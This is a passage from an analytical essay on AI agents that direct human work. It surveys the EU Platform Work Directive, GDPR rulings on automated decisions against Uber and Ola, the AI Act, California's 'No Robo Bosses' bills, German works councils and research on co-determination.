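| Refusal, stopping and appeal | Mistakes are expensive for the firm | Mistakes mainly hurt the workers |
| Practice at planning | The agent often fails | The agent rarely fails |
| A named person for targets | Customers or insurers demand one | The owner benefits if nobody is clearly responsible |

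An owner can start with the shared plan and the right to stop, which require little training and can prevent expensive mistakes. Open methods come next, because an owner can test them on a few shifts and keep them where they work. Practice at planning is the hardest to justify commercially, since its main benefit comes in an emergency that may be years away and may affect a whole industry at once.

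Outside support could come from a law, a union agreement or customers who are willing to pay more. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive safety checks in order to offer lower prices, and therefore want mandatory "safety floors" that nobody can bypass. A minimum set of rights for workers would work the same way. If every warehouse had to pay for the meeting and the planning practice, none would lose orders to local rivals by doing so, but they could still lose orders to warehouses across the border.

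## Laws and collective bargaining over software that directs work

An owner who lets packers plan their own shift can withdraw that right a month later unless a law or a contract prevents it. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the most detailed law on software that manages people. It sets results that each member state had to achieve through its own legislation by 2 December 2026.

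### What the directive requires

The directive applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise paid work through an app and use software to monitor people or make decisions about them. By a worker's first day, the company must explain in plain language what the software monitors, which decisions it makes or supports, and how much weight it gives to the main criteria. The company must explain again before any change that affects working conditions.

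Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons for such a decision, or for a refusal to pay for finished work, by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply in writing. It must correct a decision that violated the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot.

At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how the software's decisions affect workers. The people who oversee the software need the authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing their job. These protections could help people like the recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues, who felt the need to defend a decision only when disagreeing with the system.

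Self-employed couriers get the explanations and reviews, but other rules protect only people who count as employees. The company may not use software to put employees under "undue pressure", and it must consult their representatives before it introduces such software or substantially changes it. If it has more than 250 workers in the country, it must also pay for an expert to advise the representatives.

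### Four countries out of 27

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of EUobserver's reporting. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

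Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by 1 December, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Unions also warn that some governments plan to use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The directive bars governments from using it to justify reducing protection, but a union might have to prove in court that a government had done so.

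Workers generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. Most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers therefore cannot yet rely on their new rights under EU law. The European Court of Justice can fine governments for delay. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late to turn a directive on whistle-blowers into national law.

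### Who employs people when an agent directs them

Software cannot legally be an employer, so Andon Labs is the employer at Andon Market, even though Luna runs the shop. An errand worker's position is less clear. The employer might be the agent's owner or the marketplace, or the worker might be self-employed.

Under the directive, courts should decide whether a worker is an employee by looking at how the work is done, including the use of software to organise it, whatever the contract calls the worker. If the facts indicate direction and control, the court must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. If an AI agent specifies a courier's route, the deadline and the angle of the photo, those instructions would be useful evidence of control.

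However, the presumption applies only to a "digital labour platform", meaning a person or company that provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, and organises people's paid work as an essential part of that service. The platform must also use automated monitoring or decision-making. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so the business behind it would have to meet this definition for the presumption to apply.

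RentAHuman is a borderline case under the directive. The introductory recitals exclude sites that only advertise requests or display available workers, but include those with a significant role in matching people to tasks. RentAHuman displays workers and lets the requester choose, which suggests that it is excluded. But it also holds the payment until the requester approves the work, which makes it look more like a site that organises work.

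The property company that hired Amir, Beth and Carla through its own agent probably falls outside the definition. Under the recitals, a platform may itself be the customer for the work, but organising people's work must be more than a minor part of its service. This company's business is letting flats, though the directive could apply if it began using its agent to arrange deliveries for other landlords.

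The Stockholm café, the clearest European example of role inversion, also falls outside the directive because it sells coffee and employs its baristas in the ordinary way. The directive's ban on dismissal by software would therefore not protect them, although Mona recruited them and supervises their work. The directive does cover many drivers whose software only matches them with passengers.

Subcontracting creates another gap. In German food delivery, riders may work for a subcontractor instead of the platform whose app directs them (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, suggests requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that banning subcontracted labour would help. The directive requires equal protection for subcontracted workers, with shared liability where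 appropriate, but lets each country choose how to provide it. An AI agent that can find and instruct subcontractors within minutes would make long subcontracting chains easier to create.

### When a human review counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, covers more employers and applies directly in every member state. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it permits such decisions, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene. A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

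On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case brought by four Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that a program used dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and two members of Uber's risk team then took the final step. A lower court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", partly because both employees had to agree, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

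The appeal court disagreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that it had let these drivers give their side. The court found that such reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account.

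A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence that the reviewer did something, and talking to the worker is good evidence. By that standard, the dismissal at Andon Market would probably count as a human decision, because the company's staff raised the matter and reviewed Luna's recommendation.

A later ruling, from December 2023, makes that less certain. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German company Schufa could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when refusing a loan. The lender had formal authority over the loan, but the court also considered how much the score determined the outcome, which is close to asking who had real authority. The score came from a separate company, so courts might treat an employer's own agent differently.

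The Amsterdam court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. Drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how it allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court ordered Ola to tell them enough to understand its decisions or challenge them. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that the Uber and Ola rulings treated assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions. The rulings covered assignment and pay as well as dismissal, but being told how the software allocates rides doesn't give drivers a right to change it.

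Enforcement has been slow. Six months after the appeal ruling, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers without any human involvement. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint in 2020 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

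Uber plans to appeal. It told the Associated Press that the fine concerned "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Euronext reports that Uber also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. If the policies did change years ago, legal pressure may have helped drivers before the fine, but a driver who lost an account in 2018 waited eight years for this outcome.

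### Europe's rules for other workplaces

The EU's AI Act would apply to the café. It classes AI as high-risk if it is used to recruit people, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Employers who use such systems have to tell workers beforehand, keep records and assign a competent person to oversee the systems. The people affected can ask for an explanation of important decisions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

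Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, Mona could not lawfully use a camera to score the baristas' moods, but the Act does not stop it from ordering them to work faster.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workplaces, so that an office worker or barista would have rights like those of a platform courier. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* lists guidance on algorithmic management alongside the Platform Work Directive. Guidance can help a willing employer, but workers cannot enforce it as the Uber drivers enforced the GDPR.

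### California and other American states

In 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have required employers to tell workers before using software to make decisions about their jobs. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone, and required a human reviewer to consider other evidence, such as a supervisor's assessment or the worker's personnel file.

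Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He shared the concern about unregulated software but thought the bill was too broad because its notice requirements would have covered even harmless tools. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a successor, SB 947, in early 2026. Like SB 7, it focused on discipline and dismissal.

Newsom also pointed to new rules from California's privacy agency. From January 2027, they require larger businesses to give notice before they let software replace or largely replace human judgement in hiring, pay, the assignment of work or dismissal. The rules don't apply if a person understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This resembles the Amsterdam court's test, except that the employer knows in advance what the reviewer has to do.

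Laws elsewhere mostly concern discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when AI is used in decisions such as hiring or dismissal, and has barred uses that discriminate. New York City requires independent bias audits of certain hiring tools.

A California law in force since 2022 requires large warehouse employers to describe each quota in writing, and bars them from enforcing any quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York, Washington and several other states have passed similar laws. These laws limit the pace of work directly, whether a manager or a program sets it. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses proper notice of their quotas. Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed.

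An AI manager would make that dispute even harder. If it gave each packer a different target every few minutes, there might be no single quota to write down, but the packers would feel the same pressure.

### Works councils and union contracts

In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five regular staff can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with the employer. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

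A works council's right to withhold consent to software depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor staff. In January 2024, a Hamburg court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because employees used their own accounts through a web browser and the employer could not see what they did there. An agent that assigns and accepts work, however, has to record who did what, so an employer would almost certainly need the council's consent to install one.

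A council could use that power to bargain over more than privacy. It might agree to the software on condition that a packer can refuse a transfer between benches, or that nobody uses the data to rank individuals. The employer also needs the council's consent to set the timing of working hours and breaks, bonus rates, and the rules for group work, though the employer decides whether to have group work at all. Most small businesses have no works council.

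Union contracts can fill some of the gaps. Just Eat's 2021 agreement with two Spanish unions gives representatives information about the app's algorithms and sets up a joint committee on them. The Teamsters' contract with UPS bars the company from firing a driver solely because of GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. The American screenwriters' 2023 contract lets writers refuse to use AI, which gives them a say in how they work. In Sweden, employers with a collective agreement must negotiate with the union before making important changes, so a union at the café could demand talks before Andon Labs gave Mona new powers. If the talks failed, Andon Labs could still decide as it liked.

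Scattered workers find it harder to bargain. American labour law gives independent contractors no right to unionise, and couriers who jointly set a minimum price could break competition law. California made an exception for ride-hailing drivers in 2025. The European Commission considers collective agreements between self-employed people and platforms to be outside the EU's ban on cartels.

Workers also need to find one another before they can bargain. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to let workers contact each other privately and forbids them to monitor those conversations or use personal data to predict who might organise. Platform software can penalise collective action. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 Bologna ruling that Deliveroo's software unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. If RentAHuman counted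 as a platform, it would have to give Amir, Beth and Carla a way to talk to each other, but they would still have to find out that they were carrying the same envelope.

### What co-determination changes

Co-determination is the German name for giving workers a share in a company's decisions, through works councils or seats on its supervisory board. Critics have long worried that this would discourage investment, because owners would expect workers to claim part of the return. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021).

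The researchers used a sudden change in German law. Until August 1994, stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but left the rule in place for most older ones. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change were otherwise similar, so a lasting difference between them probably came from the board seats. They also compared these companies with limited liability companies of the same ages, in case 1994 had been an unusual time to start a business.

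Companies with worker representatives built up more capital, both in total and per worker. They outsourced less, and their profitability showed no clear change. Workers' wages did not rise. This kind of co-determination, in which workers hold a minority of board seats, therefore does not seem to reduce investment as feared or raise pay as hoped.

A likely reason is that owners can outvote a third of the board. Jäger and Schoefer, with Jarkko Harju, also studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers representation in firms with at least 150 employees. The law slightly raised productivity and had at most small benefits for job quality. In interviews and surveys, people described representation mainly as a way of sharing information, and the formal authority workers gained brought them little real authority.

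These studies cover board seats and related forms of representation, and human managers made the decisions involved. A works council that can block a monitoring system has a stronger right than a director who can be outvoted, so it might achieve more.

### Single decisions and the whole plan

The table compares how far the directive and a German works council reach into each of the eight decision rights.

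| Decision right | Platform Work Directive | German works council |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nothing | Information, in larger companies |
| Targets | Consultation on major changes to the software | Consent to bonus and piece rates |
| Decomposition | Nothing direct | Discussion of new work processes; consent to the rules of group work |
| Assignment | Explanation of the criteria; a human decision before an account closes | A hearing before any dismissal; a limited veto over transfers |
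| Method | Nothing direct | Consent to technology that can monitor people |
| Pace | No undue pressure on employees | Consent to working hours and breaks |
| Acceptance | Written reasons and a review if the company refuses to pay | Consent to software that rates performance |
| Stopping | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The directive protects workers most after software has acted against an individual, such as by closing an account or withholding pay. It gives workers little influence over targets and almost none over how an agent divides the work. The GDPR and the California bills have the same emphasis. For example, a packer could successfully appeal every rejected box and still spend each shift on one narrow task at a speed set by the agent.

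Even for single decisions, a right to review may be worth little to someone who does small jobs. Suppose a marketplace refuses to pay a courier €10, and writing a complaint takes half an hour, in which the courier could have earned €6. Complaining makes financial sense only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The directive partly solves this by letting representatives request reviews on workers' behalf, so a union could combine a thousand such complaints.

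Defenders of review rights can reply that courts can enforce them. A judge can check whether a person reviewed a decision, whether the worker received reasons and whether the answer came within two weeks. A right to "a say over targets" is much vaguer, because the judge would have to decide how much say is enough and might end up making management decisions for the warehouse. An enforceable right to review could therefore help more people than a broader right that employers ignore.

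This is a good argument for drafting broader rights carefully, but it does not show that they are unenforceable. German law avoids the problem by requiring consent and sending disputes to a conciliation board, so the judge only has to check that the employer followed the procedure. The quota laws avoid it by setting a limit that an inspector can verify. Review rights have been difficult to enforce against Uber, which could point to its lawyers, written protocols and risk team.

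Consent works best where the same people come to work every week and can elect a representative. A courier hired for one afternoon cannot elect one. Fixed limits, such as a minimum payment for a cancelled errand, suit such workers better because they protect even someone who has never met a colleague and will not work for the same agent again.
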